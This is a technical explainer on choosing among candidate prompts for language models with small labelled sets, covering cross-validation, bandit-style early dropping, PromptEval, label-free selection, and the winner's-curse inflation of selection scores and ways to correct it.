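In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021), Ethan Perez, Douwe Kiela and Kyunghyun Cho gave each model only five labelled examples of a task and used the same five to choose the prompt. Most of the tasks asked the model to complete a fact, such as where Dante was born. These tasks covered 41 types of fact, with about 12 candidate prompts for each. The study included nine models, the largest of which was GPT-3.

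They tried two ways of choosing. Cross-validation hides one of the five examples, puts the other four in the prompt as demonstrations, and checks how much probability the model gives to the hidden answer. It does this for each example in turn and averages the results:

CV(p) = (1/N) × Σ −log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, p, the other N − 1 examples).

Here N is 5, xᵢ is a question and yᵢ is its correct answer. The prompt with the lowest value is chosen. Minimum description length instead puts the examples in order, and the model predicts each answer using the earlier examples as demonstrations, so it has none for the first answer and four for the last. The name comes from data compression, because a model that predicts the answers well could be used to store them in fewer bits. Perez and colleagues averaged both measures over all 120 orders of the five examples.

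Neither method worked well. The prompts they selected scored 5 to 7 points below the prompt that did best on held-out questions, and closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best one. For GPT-3, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick. For most of the smaller models, the prompt it selected beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time. Some of the 5 to 7 points is probably luck, because the best prompt seems to have been picked using the same held-out questions it was scored on.

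Perez and colleagues tried spending more computation on each estimate, penalising prompts whose results varied, and raising the number of examples to 40, but none of these fixed the problem. An accuracy of 70% on 40 questions still has a standard error of 7 points, which helps explain why the last attempt failed.

Scoring prompts by log probability may have made the selection worse. Perez and colleagues used it because accuracy on five examples would produce many ties, but one confident mistake can outweigh several good answers. Suppose prompt A gives the correct answer a probability of 0.3 on all five examples, while prompt B gives it 0.9 on four and 0.001 on the fifth. The average loss (negative log probability) is 1.20 for A and 1.47 for B, so cross-validation picks A. Yet B gets four answers right, and A could get all five wrong if some other answer is more probable each time.

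The main change since 2021 is that models now follow an instruction without needing demonstrations, so every labelled example can go towards scoring the candidates. The arithmetic of small samples is the same as before. Even so, people often tune a prompt on a few dozen examples and find that it works on new ones. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, offer an explanation, which is that useful prompts tend to be natural sentences, and there are far fewer of those than there are possible strings of words. A standard result in learning theory turns this into a limit on the true error rate:

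true error ≤ measured error + √((−log P(p) + log(m/δ)) / 2m).

P(p) is the probability that a language model gives to the prompt's text before anyone looks at the m examples used for scoring. The limit holds with probability 1 − δ. A short, predictable prompt has a high P(p) and therefore a small penalty.

Madras and colleagues tested a related formula on a dataset of online comments, using Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify each comment as hate speech or not. Optimising only for accuracy produced a long prompt listing race, religion and other characteristics. Also minimising the formula's upper limit on error produced "Is this hate speech?" With 160 examples and δ = 0.1, the penalty in the formula above would be 53 points for the long prompt and 28 for the short one. The long prompt had the lower error on the examples used for tuning (8.7% against 13.1%) but the higher error on the test set (14.1%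 against 11.2%). This supports preferring the simpler of two similar candidates, although the evidence comes from only one dataset. The limits are too loose to use for choosing a prompt, since their formula guaranteed only that the short prompt's error was below 46.8%.

### The winner changes with the questions

Selection sets of 50 to 200 examples are more common than sets of five. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested how reliably sets of this size identify the best prompt in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*. They wrote 20 prompts for GSM8K and 20 for MMLU and ran them on three small open models. They ranked each group of 20 prompts on random draws of 50, 100 and 200 questions, making five draws of each size. The table shows how well the five rankings from the 200-question draws agreed with each other.

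| Model | Dataset | Average Spearman's rho | Pairs of draws with the same winner | Different winners in five draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | GSM8K | 0.88 | 2 of 10 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B | MMLU | 0.60 | 0 of 10 | 5 |
| Phi-3 mini | GSM8K | 0.91 | 2 of 10 | 3 |
| Phi-3 mini | MMLU | 0.82 | 3 of 10 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 0.67 | 3 of 10 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MMLU | 0.86 | 1 of 10 | 4 |

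The top-ranked prompt kept changing between draws even where the rankings agreed closely. Rank correlation covers all 20 prompts, and it stayed high because the bad prompts were near the bottom in every draw. The top few prompts had similar scores, so a few questions could reorder them. With 50 questions per draw, the average rank correlation (rho) was lower, between 0.28 and 0.76. Du and colleagues describe MMLU as the more stable dataset, but in their figures it is more stable only for Qwen.

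The winning instruction can change without much loss in score. If the five best candidates' true scores are within a point of each other, picking any of them loses at most a point. The evaluator's main concern is regret, the difference between the best candidate's true score and the chosen candidate's.

Du and colleagues propose choosing by a lower confidence bound, which subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each candidate's average:

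LCBᵢ = s̄ᵢ − z × σᵢ / √K.

Here s̄ᵢ is candidate i's average score over K draws, σᵢ is the standard deviation of its scores across the draws, and z sets the size of the margin. They used z = 1. Suppose two candidates get these scores in five draws:

| | Scores | Average | σ | LCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 66, 76, 70, 78, 70 | 72 | 4.9 | 69.8 |
| Candidate B | 69, 73, 70, 72, 71 | 71 | 1.6 | 70.3 |

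The plain average favours A, while the lower bound favours B because its scores are steadier.

They tested the rule by choosing a prompt using four of the five draws and scoring it on the fifth, holding out each draw in turn. Across the 18 combinations of model, dataset and number of questions, the lower bound did better than the plain average in six, the same in eight and worse in four. The paper says the lower bound always matched or beat the average on GSM8K, but it did worse in two of the nine GSM8K combinations. The average gain was 0.4 points, all of it from Qwen with 50 GSM8K questions, where accuracy rose from 22.8% to 31.2%.

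The results may be weak because, among candidates with similar true scores, differences in standard deviation over five draws are mostly due to chance. If only the draw of questions varies, the true standard deviation of a candidate's score depends only on its true score and the number of questions, so it is almost the same for these candidates. With 100 questions per draw, A and B in the example would both have a true standard deviation of about 4.5 points, and B's steadier scores would be due to chance.

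For Qwen on GSM8K with 200 questions, the held-out scores of the prompts chosen by average had a standard deviation of about 16 points. The draw of questions explains a standard deviation of only about 3 points, so something else must have varied. The lower-bound rule's two largest gains were for this model and dataset. A lower bound is therefore most likely to help when some candidates' scores are less certain than others, for instance because they were tested on fewer questions.

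### Dropping weak candidates early

Giving every candidate the same number of questions wastes calls on candidates that are clearly bad. Statisticians call the problem of avoiding this waste "best-arm identification". The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A player has several machines with unknown payouts and wants to find the best one in as few pulls as possible. Here, each prompt is an arm, and running it on one random question is a pull.

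*Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (2023) made this connection early on. The methods it considers include successive rejects, which works in phases and drops the lowest-scoring candidate at the end of each, and UCB, which keeps testing whichever candidate might still be the best. UCB is designed to collect high scores during testing, whereas someone choosing a prompt cares only about the final pick.

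Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification*, tested several such methods under a tight budget. The simplest is sequential halving, which divides the calls equally among rounds and drops the worse half of the candidates after each round. With 30 candidates and 150 calls, it goes roughly like this:

1. All 30 candidates answer one question each.
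2. The best 15 answer two questions each.
3. The best eight answer three or four each.
4. The best four answer seven each.
5. The last two answer 15 each, and the one with the higher score wins.

Testing every candidate equally would give each one five questions. Halving gives the finalists several times as many, but it may drop a good candidate after one unlucky answer in the first round.

The trade was worthwhile on the 12 language tasks that Shi and colleagues examined most closely. With GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, the prompts chosen by halving were about 15% more accurate, in relative terms, than those from equal testing, and 5% to 6% more accurate than those from UCB. A variant that can drop a candidate after every call did about as well. The gains shrank as the budget grew, and at about 30 questions per candidate, all the methods performed about equally well.

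Shi and colleagues also tried choosing among 150 candidate prompts with only 100 calls, which left some untested. They turned each prompt's text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, and used the results of tested prompts to predict those of untested ones. This beat earlier methods that also used embeddings.

However, a random sample can be hard to beat. Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *Explore More, Validate Less*, had an optimiser build a pool of 100 prompts and ran only 20 of them on the full selection set. They picked the 20 either mostly at random or with a small neural network that favoured prompts with high predicted scores and prompts unlike those already tested. Over five benchmarks and two models, neither method was consistently better. Random selection is likely to find a good prompt, because 20 prompts drawn at random from 100 have about a 90% chance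 of including at least one of the best ten, though only a 20% chance of including the best one.

All these methods fix the budget in advance. The alternative, as *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation* (2024) explains, is to fix the required confidence and keep testing until the evidence is strong enough. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) uses cost to decide when to stop. For each candidate, the program calculates a threshold, which is how good the best alternative would have to be before testing that candidate further was no longer worth the money. It tests the candidate with the highest threshold next, and stops when that candidate has already answered every question.

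The program can also recommend a candidate at any earlier point, and for this it uses a lower bound. Suppose that before testing, the evaluator expects a candidate to score 50, give or take 20, and that the score on a batch of ten questions has a standard error of 15. Candidate A then scores 80% on one batch, and candidate B averages 72% over four. Combining these results with the initial expectation gives:

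| | Questions | Measured score | Estimate | Uncertainty | Estimate minus uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 10 | 80 | 69.2 | 12.0 | 57.2 |
| Candidate B | 40 | 72 | 69.3 | 7.0 | 62.3 |

The estimates are almost the same because one good batch isn't enough to move A's estimate far from 50. B has the higher lower bound because it has been tested on four times as many questions. This difference in uncertainty is real, unlike the one in the example with five equal draws.

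On four benchmarks, Xie and colleagues often reached almost zero regret at 1% to 2% of the cost of running every candidate on every question. The stopping rule usually took effect at 1% to 10% of that cost. Their candidates could differ in model and settings as well as prompt, which probably makes them easier to tell apart than 20 rewordings of one instruction.

### Estimating a hundred scores from two hundred answers

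Dropping candidates early saves calls but leaves only rough scores for the losers. An evaluator who wants the average over the pool, or a low percentile, needs usable estimates for all of them. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, developed PromptEval for this purpose. It borrows a model from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different questions:

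P(prompt i gets question j right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ)).

θᵢ is the quality of the prompt and βⱼ is the difficulty of the question. Suppose prompt A gets half of a few hard questions right (β = 1) and prompt B gets three quarters of a few easy ones right (β = −0.6). The raw scores favour B, by 75% to 50%. But these results correspond to θ = 1 for A and θ = 0.5 for B, so on questions of average difficulty (β = 0) the model predicts 73% for A and 62% for B.

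PromptEval works in four steps:

1. It picks pairs of prompts and questions so that every prompt answers about the same number of questions and every question comes up about equally often.
2. It runs the language model on those pairs and marks the answers.
3. It fits θ and β to the marks. In most versions, θ depends on features of the prompt's text, such as an embedding, so that similar prompts share information.
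4. It estimates each prompt's score by combining the marks it has with predictions for the questions that the prompt never answered.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested this with 200 to 1,600 answers per task, using MMLU and the results that Mizrahi and colleagues had collected for LMENTRY and BIG-bench Hard. For an MMLU subject with 100 prompts, 200 answers are two questions per prompt, or about 0.9% of the total. That was enough to estimate the median score accurately, but extreme values, such as the 5th and 95th percentiles, usually needed more answers. For MMLU as a whole, they report accurate percentiles with the computation needed to run two prompts in full instead of 100.

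PromptEval did much better than averaging each prompt's scores, but averaging is a weak baseline at the smallest budget, because a prompt with two scores can only average 0%, 50% or 100%. PromptEval's advantage was smaller with a fifth as many prompts.

The main error measure also says little about finding the best prompt. It sorts the true scores and the estimated scores separately, then averages the gaps between them:

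error = (1/I) × Σ |S₍ᵢ₎ − Ŝ₍ᵢ₎|,

where I is the number of prompts and S₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th lowest score. If three prompts truly score 60, 70 and 80 and the estimates are 80, 70 and 60, the error is zero, although the estimates put the worst prompt first. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore tested the choice of a best prompt separately. They combined their model with early dropping, and regret was lower than with the comparable method from Shi and colleagues.

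A weakness for both uses is that the formula allows no interaction between prompt and question. If one prompt has a higher θ than another, the formula predicts it will do better on every question. That doesn't hold for tasks like the AIME problems that Gao and colleagues studied, where the best prompt varied from question to question.

The same paper includes a study of 15 open models on all 57 MMLU subjects, using 100 prompts that differed in separators, spacing and punctuation. Averaged over all the subjects, the choice of prompt made little difference, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every prompt. Within a single subject, the gap between a model's best and worst prompts was typically about 10 points. Part of that gap is chance, since a subject has only about 250 questions on average.

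For each model, they also measured whether the 57 subjects ranked the prompts in the same order. Kendall's W, which would average about 0.02 for 57 unrelated rankings, was 0.45 for Gemma-7B-it, 0.10 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 0.06 for Flan-T5-XXL. For most models, the best prompt for one subject is therefore a poor predictor of the best prompt for another. A low W can also mean that a model does about equally well with every prompt, so the order is mostly noise. Models also agreed little with each other within a subject, where W across the 15 models was at most about 0.25, compared with 0.07 expected by chance. Results from other subjects or models are therefore a poor substitute for labelled examples of the task itself.

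### Choosing without any labels

Some methods use unlabelled questions, which are usually much easier to collect than labelled ones. The simplest is to pick the candidate with the lowest perplexity, as *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (2022) proposes. That paper measures the perplexity of the whole prompt, including the question but not the answer, and averages it over 1,000 questions.

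*An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels* (2022) looks at the model's answers instead. It picks the prompt with the highest mutual information between question and answer, meaning the one under which the answer depends most on the question:

MI = H(average of the answer probabilities) − average of H(answer probabilities for each question).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, which for two options runs from 0 bits when one is certain to 1 bit when they are equally likely. The first term is high when the model uses all the answers about equally often, and the second is low when it is confident about each question. Suppose a model has to label film reviews as positive or negative:

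| | Probability of "positive", first half of the reviews | Second half | First term | Second term | MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Prompt 1 scores highest because the model confidently separates the reviews into two groups. With prompt 2 it labels every review positive, and with prompt 3 it is guessing. But a prompt that led the model to swap the two labels would also have a mutual information of 0.53, even though nearly every answer would be wrong. The paper found a strong correlation between mutual information and accuracy, and for GPT-3 the prompts chosen this way were close to the best available, but it warns that high mutual information doesn't guarantee high accuracy.

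*Improving Probability-based Prompt Selection Through Unified Evaluation and Analysis* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compares the main label-free methods on 13 datasets with 100 prompts each. It covers ten models with 1.3 to 66 billion parameters, reports similar trends in all of them, and gives detailed results for OPT 2.7B. The score is macro F1, which penalises both wrong labels and missed ones and gives every label equal weight.

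No method was best on every dataset. Choosing by perplexity did no better on average than picking a prompt at random. This may be partly because the question could come anywhere in these prompts, whereas the original study always put it first. The best existing method used a version of the first term alone, and the prompts it chose reached 88% of the best prompt's F1. That method does well when the correct labels are about equally common and badly when they aren't, because it rewards prompts that lead the model to use every label equally often.

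Yang and colleagues then improved on mutual information. One variant reached 95% of the best prompt's F1, but it picked a different prompt for every question, so it doesn't help someone who needs a single instruction. Another picked one prompt for the whole dataset and corrected for the model's bias toward certain labels by dividing each label's probability by its average over all the questions. It reached 97% of the F1 that the best prompt got with the same correction. These percentages make every method look somewhat better than it is, because even an average prompt gets a good part of the best prompt's score.

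Such methods need the probability of each possible answer, so they suit classification better than tasks where a model reasons at length before replying. Agreement between answers is easier to measure. Yang and colleagues included a method that has all the candidate prompts vote on each question and picks the prompt whose answers most often match the result. This method fails if most of the prompts are wrong in the same way. *K2P* (2026) replaces the vote with a teacher model's answers. The teacher's mistakes can distort the comparison between two prompts only on questions where the prompts give different answers. K2P had the highest average accuracy of the label-free methods tested in six of eight settings, though it didn't always select the best prompt it had generated.

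Label-free methods are probably most useful for cutting down a large pool of instructions. An evaluator with 100 candidates and 50 labelled examples could keep the top 10 or 20 by agreement or mutual information, then use the labelled examples to choose among them.

### When two candidates are too close to separate

Two candidates that have answered the same questions should be compared question by question. The questions that both get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which is better. Let b be the number that only candidate A gets right and c the number that only candidate B gets right. The standard error of b − c is about √(b + c), so a reasonable rule is to treat the two as tied unless

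|b − c| > 2 × √(b + c).

Suppose A gets 74 of 100 questions right and B gets 70, with b = 10 and c = 6. The difference of 4 is below the threshold of 8, so they are tied. If the same 16 disagreements had split 13 to 3, the difference of 10 would have been enough to prefer A. With fewer than about ten disagreements, the rule is slightly too lenient and an exact sign test is safer.

A larger pool of prompts needs a stricter threshold, because the top scorer is more likely to have come first by luck. *ESPO* (2026), which chooses among about ten prompts using 30 examples, treats this as a multiple testing problem. It draws 30 examples from the original 30 with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and records which prompt scores highest. It repeats this 20 times and chooses the prompt with the most wins. A low share of wins is a useful warning sign, since a prompt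 that wins only 7 of the 20 rounds has no secure lead. But redrawing can't correct for the original 30 examples being unrepresentative.

For a pool of 20 candidates, replacing the 2 in the rule above with a 3 is enough. An evaluator who keeps every candidate tied with the leader under this threshold will keep the truly best one at least 95% of the time.

The evaluator should also decide beforehand how small a difference is too small to matter. Statisticians call this an indifference zone, an idea that *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) traces to Bechhofer in 1954. The evaluator then looks for a candidate that is very probably within, say, two points of the best, which is much easier than finding the best. If two candidates disagree on 16% of questions, it takes about 400 questions for a true lead of four points to reach two standard errors, and about 1,600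 for a lead of two points.

If the leaders are tied and more labelled examples are available, the evaluator should use them to test only the current leader and its strongest rival, not the whole pool. If the labels run out first, or the remaining difference is clearly inside the indifference zone, the evaluator can choose on other grounds. ESPO, for example, picks the shorter prompt, which also costs less to run.

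## How picking the top scorer inflates its score, and how to correct it

The luck that makes the top prompt change from one sample of questions to the next also inflates the winning prompt's score. Each prompt's measured score may be as likely to be too high as too low, but the highest of several such scores is usually too high, and the luck behind it won't carry over to new questions. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It affects honest and careful evaluators too, and its size is fairly easy to work out.

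### Twenty prompts of equal quality

Suppose an evaluator has 20 prompts that all have a true score of 70%, and tests each one on its own random set of 200 questions. Each measured score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 percentage points. Some prompts will score 67% and others 73%, although none is better than the rest.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, the largest of 20 independent errors averages 1.87 standard errors. This multiplier, κ, depends only on the number of prompts. It is 0.56 for two prompts, 1.03 for four and 2.51 for 100. With 20 prompts and a standard error of 3.2 points, the winner's score will be about 1.87 × 3.2 = 6 points too high on average, so a reader would see about 76% for a prompt whose true score is 70%.

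Evaluators nearly always run all the prompts on the same questions, which makes the bias smaller. An easy set of questions raises all 20 scores together, so it doesn't help one prompt beat another. If the errors of any two prompts have a correlation of 0.75, shared luck accounts for 75% of the error variance. The remaining error, which is specific to each prompt, has a standard deviation of 3.24 × √0.25 = 1.62 points. Only this part affects which prompt wins, so the expected excess halves to 1.87 × 1.62 = 3 points. Shared luck still affects the reported score, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, but it lowers the score as often as it raises it.

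An evaluator can calculate the correlation between two prompts from their marks on each question. If both prompts have 70% accuracy and the correlation is 0.75, their marks differ on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.25 = 10.5% of questions, or 21 out of 200. Prompts that disagree less often than this share more of their random error, so picking the top scorer inflates its score less.

Most pools contain better and worse prompts, so some of the winner's lead is real. Suppose the true scores vary around the pool's average with a standard deviation of 2 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(2² + 1.62²) = 2.57 points, and the winner appears 1.87 × 2.57 = 4.8 points above the average. True differences make up 2² / (2² + 1.62²), or 60%, of the variance in the measured scores. On average, the same share of the winner's lead is real, which is about 2.9 points, and the remaining 1.9 points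 are luck.

The table repeats this calculation for other numbers of prompts and questions.

| Prompts | Questions | Winner's measured lead over the average | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 7.1 | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| 20 | 200 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 200 | 6.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 |

Scoring the prompts on more questions shrinks the winner's measured lead but increases its real advantage. Adding more prompts to the pool increases the real advantage and the inflation from luck in the same proportion, so a larger search is still worthwhile, but the winning score needs a larger correction.

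### The general formula and its assumptions

The same reasoning gives a general formula, which appears in Hu and Tang (2026), *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. Their subject is systems that revise their own instructions and keep a revision if it scores better than the current version. For the best of K revisions, the expected overstatement of its gain is

(1 − h²) × σ × κ + E(c), with σ² = s² + e² and h² = s² / σ².

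Here s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true gains, and e is the standard deviation of the errors specific to each candidate. h² is the share of the winner's lead that is real, 60% in the example. The last term, E(c), is the average of the error that all the candidates share, which is zero when the questions are fresh.

The formula assumes that the true gains come independently from one normal distribution, the errors are normal and equally large for every candidate, and nobody has used the questions for an earlier choice. Hu and Tang tested it on small Qwen models that wrote four revisions of their own instruction at a time. They ran every revision on 600 held-out questions, then repeatedly used a few of these to select a winner and the rest to measure the true gains. The formula's estimate of the share of the winner's lead that was real was off by 0.064 on average. The estimate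 was too high when a few revisions were disastrous, which a normal distribution doesn't allow for. Using the actual distribution of gains cut the error to 0.034. With only 16 selection questions, between 1% and 51% of the winner's measured lead was real, depending on the model and task.

The formula also covers only the choice of the best candidate. Many optimisers then keep that candidate only if it beats the current prompt, and this filter creates a bias even with one candidate. Suppose a revision is truly 3 points worse than the current prompt and the measured difference has a standard error of 3 points. The revision will look better about 16% of the time, and in those cases it will appear 1.6 points better on average, which is 4.6 points too high. Such filters matter because most revisions are harmful. After the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4% to 39% of later rewrites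 in Hu and Tang's runs improved on the previous version.

### How large the gap is in practice

Hu and Tang then fixed their hypotheses in advance and ran a larger experiment, with four combinations of model and task and eight runs of each. The tasks were sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting messages sent to a bank (Banking77) and solving mathematics problems (GSM8K). Each run used the same selection set for 20 rounds. The final prompt's selection score was 13 to 20 points above its accuracy on 600 held-out questions when the selection set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points above when it had 256. In one combination, the selection score in the 16-question runs rose by an average of 12.5 points, while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

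They found the same problem in the scores GEPA uses to choose its prompts. The table shows GEPA's gains with 16 selection questions, averaged over five runs with Qwen3.5-4B as the task model.

| Task | Gain on the selection set | Gain on 600 held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 selection questions, the two gains differed by at most 3 points. These results don't cast doubt on GEPA's published gains, which Agrawal and colleagues measured on separate test sets. Sixteen questions is a very small selection set, but with the same number of model calls, GEPA's prompts were about as good with 16 questions as with 256, because testing each candidate on fewer questions left enough calls to try about ten times as many candidates. A small selection set can therefore be good enough for finding a prompt even when its scores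 are far too high to report.

The formula predicted GEPA's overstatement only roughly. Where the overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the prediction, probably because GEPA had already used the selection set to decide which prompts to build on. For MIPROv2 on TREC, the formula predicted an overstatement of 9.0 points, but the actual overstatement was 5.5.

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) reports a smaller gap across more varied tasks. GPT-5 revised prompts for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini in up to three rounds, on tasks that included legal classification, mathematics, following instructions and removing private details from requests. In the 17 runs that produced a new prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the selection sets and 5.2 points on the test sets, so the test gain was about two thirds of the selection gain. The paper also gives this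 share as 61%, but its table supports 66%.

These data are too limited to measure the winner's curse. The selection sets had 14 to 32 questions and the test sets 30 to 66, and Mitra and Mahmud ran each setup once. Across the 17 runs, the average gain was 2.7 points larger on the selection set than on the test set, but the standard error of that difference is about 2 points, so it could be chance. Picking the top scorer also can't be the whole explanation, because eight of the runs returned the last prompt written. In those eight, the average gain was 7.8 points on the selection set and 3.4 on the test set. In the nine that returned the top scorer, it was 8.0 and 6.7. The optimiser also received the selection questions and their answers from the second round on, so some prompts may have become too specific to them.

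One of their runs shows how unreliable a small selection set can be. A new prompt raised GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy at deciding whether evidence counts as hearsay from 76% to 96% on 25 selection questions, but on 49 test questions the model went from 35 correct answers to only 36. The prompt fixed seven test answers and broke six, so users would notice a considerable change in behaviour even though the average hardly moved.

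Giving the optimiser the test questions inflates the score far more than choosing on a small set does. In a separate run on the hearsay task, an earlier version of Mitra and Mahmud's program raised the number of correct answers on 64 test questions from 44 to 47 (73.4%) without access to those questions. When it received the same questions as feedback, it reached 61 (95.3%). This was a single run, but a difference of 14 answers is hard to attribute to chance.

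### Luck or memorised answers

A selection score can be too high because the winning prompt was lucky or because the optimiser copied answers into it. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, tried to tell these two causes apart. They used GEPA to improve the two prompts of an agent that searches a collection of documents and writes a report with citations. The agent's reward for each task ranged from 0 to 1. A wrong answer earned 0, and otherwise the reward depended on whether the citations were relevant and supported the claims. Language models did most of the judging.

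GEPA learned from 24 training tasks and chose its best prompt on 24 selection tasks. Lumer and colleagues then tested that prompt on 500 other tasks. No topic appeared in more than one of the three sets. They ran the whole search three times:

| Run | Gain on 24 selection tasks | Gain on 500 test tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 | 0.03 |

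The gain on new tasks was real in every run, but in run 1 it would have looked 2.6 times as large if measured on the selection tasks.

Memorisation does not seem to be the cause, even though nearly half of the winning prompt in run 1 consisted of training questions with their answers. When Lumer and colleagues retested the agent on those 24 questions, the reward was 0.090 higher than with the original prompt. This was about the same as the gain on new topics, so the copied answers gave no extra benefit. The selection tasks also shared no topics with the training tasks, so copied answers could hardly have raised the selection score.

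The remaining explanation, which Lumer and colleagues favour, is luck in choosing among a few prompts on 24 tasks with an inconsistent judge. Judging by the formula, luck seems to explain most of the gap, though perhaps not all of it. In run 1, the change in reward had a standard deviation of about 0.32 across test tasks, which gives a standard error of 0.065 for a gain measured on 24 tasks. The top scorer among six equally good revisions with independent errors would score about 1.27 × 0.065 = 0.08 too high. The actual gap averaged 0.11 over the three runs. Part of the gap in run 1 came from the original prompt, which happened to score 0.03 lower on the selection tasks than on the test tasks.

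The study covers one agent and one collection of news articles, and Lumer and colleagues didn't test whether a larger selection set would close the gap. In a side experiment, they gave the optimiser a single overall score instead of feedback on each aspect of the citations. Over two runs, the reward rose by an average of 0.040 on the selection tasks and fell by 0.021 on 120 test tasks, so scores can improve on the selection set even when performance on new tasks gets worse.

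### An untouched test set

The simplest remedy is to score the chosen prompt on questions that weren't used to choose it. Luck on the selection set doesn't affect this new score, so the score is unbiased no matter how many prompts the evaluator tried or how the search worked.

Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, suggest splitting the labelled examples into three parts: 10–20% for writing and revising prompts freely, 40–60% for choosing among a fixed list of finished prompts, and 20–30% for scoring the winner. Revising a prompt after seeing its results on the second part brings the bias back.

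Labelled examples held back for testing can't be used to choose the prompt. With 500 labelled examples, a test set of 125 gives a 70% score a standard error of 4.1 points. If the evaluator of the 20 prompts at the start of this section held back 50 of the 200 questions for testing, the test score would have a standard error of 6.5 points. The winner's score on all 200 questions is biased upwards by 1.9 points, but its typical error, counting bias and noise together, is under 4 points, so it will often be closer to the prompt's true accuracy than the test score. The test score is still the better one to publish, because it is unbiased and an ordinary confidence interval describes its error correctly.

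A final check on unused questions takes few model calls compared with a full search. In runs that used 16 questions to select prompts, Hu and Tang scored the starting prompt and the current one on 64 unused questions late in each run. This took 128 answers, a tenth of what the search had used. It removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is still as large as many real gains, so confirming an improvement of a few points would take several hundred questions.

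Stricter rules for accepting revisions during the search are a poor substitute. Hu and Tang tried accepting a revision only if it passed a significance test, or only if it won on both halves of the selection set. On TREC, the significance test rejected good revisions along with bad ones, which lost 7 to 12 points of real improvement, and over whole runs no rule reliably beat keeping whichever version scored higher.

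### Nested cross-validation and repeated splits

An evaluator who can't spare a test set can let every question take a turn in one. With 200 questions in five groups of 40, nested cross-validation works like this:

1. Set one group aside and choose the best prompt using the other 160 questions.
2. Score that prompt on the 40 questions set aside.
3. Repeat this for each of the other four groups and average the five scores.
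4. Choose the prompt to use in practice from all 200 questions.

Each chosen prompt is scored only on questions that were not used to choose it. If anything, the average is slightly low, because each choice used 160 questions instead of 200.

Fang and colleagues think the method has less to offer here than in ordinary machine learning, where each round trains a new model. A language model's weights stay fixed, so if its output isn't random, a prompt gives the same answer to a question whichever group the question is in. For a fixed pool of prompts, though, this also means the method needs little extra compute, since the evaluator runs each prompt once on every question and the rest is arithmetic. With a prompt optimiser it needs much more, because the whole search has to run five more times.

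The five rounds may choose five different prompts, so the average describes how well this way of choosing works. The prompt that the evaluator ends up using may do better or worse than that average. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that how well the method works is usually what matters, because readers want to know what they would get by running the same search themselves.

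Their method, SIREN, freezes a shortlist of prompts once the search has ended. It then takes questions that the search never used and splits them many times into a part for choosing and a part for scoring. It averages the scores and calculates a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the choice. The mathematical guarantee holds only for that shortlist, and it requires the choice to change smoothly with the scores, so SIREN gives each prompt a weight instead of picking one. With the setting used in the main experiments, two prompts that score 80% and 70% get weights of 52.5% and 47.5%. The result is close to the shortlist's average, so it may be well below the score of the prompt that a developer would use.

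### Shrinking the winner's lead

If there are no spare labels, the evaluator can correct the score by estimating from the existing marks what share of the winner's lead over the average is real. Suppose 20 prompts average 70% on 200 questions, the winner has 74.8%, and the measured scores have a variance of 6.6. If pairs of prompts disagree on 10.5% of questions, the variance due to each prompt's own luck is 10,000 × 0.105 / (2 × 200) = 2.6. The other 4.0 must come from true differences between the prompts, so the real share is 4.0 / 6.6, or 60%. The corrected score is 70 + 0.6 × 4.8 = 72.9%.

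Shrinking works well on average. In one of Hu and Tang's checks with 16 questions, it reduced the mean overstatement of the winners' lead from 5.0 to 0.6 points. But it can't correct luck that affects all the prompts alike, and a small selection set gives only a rough estimate of the real share. Over whole runs with 16 questions, the average error ranged from 8.5 points too low to 5.8 points too high, depending on the model and task.

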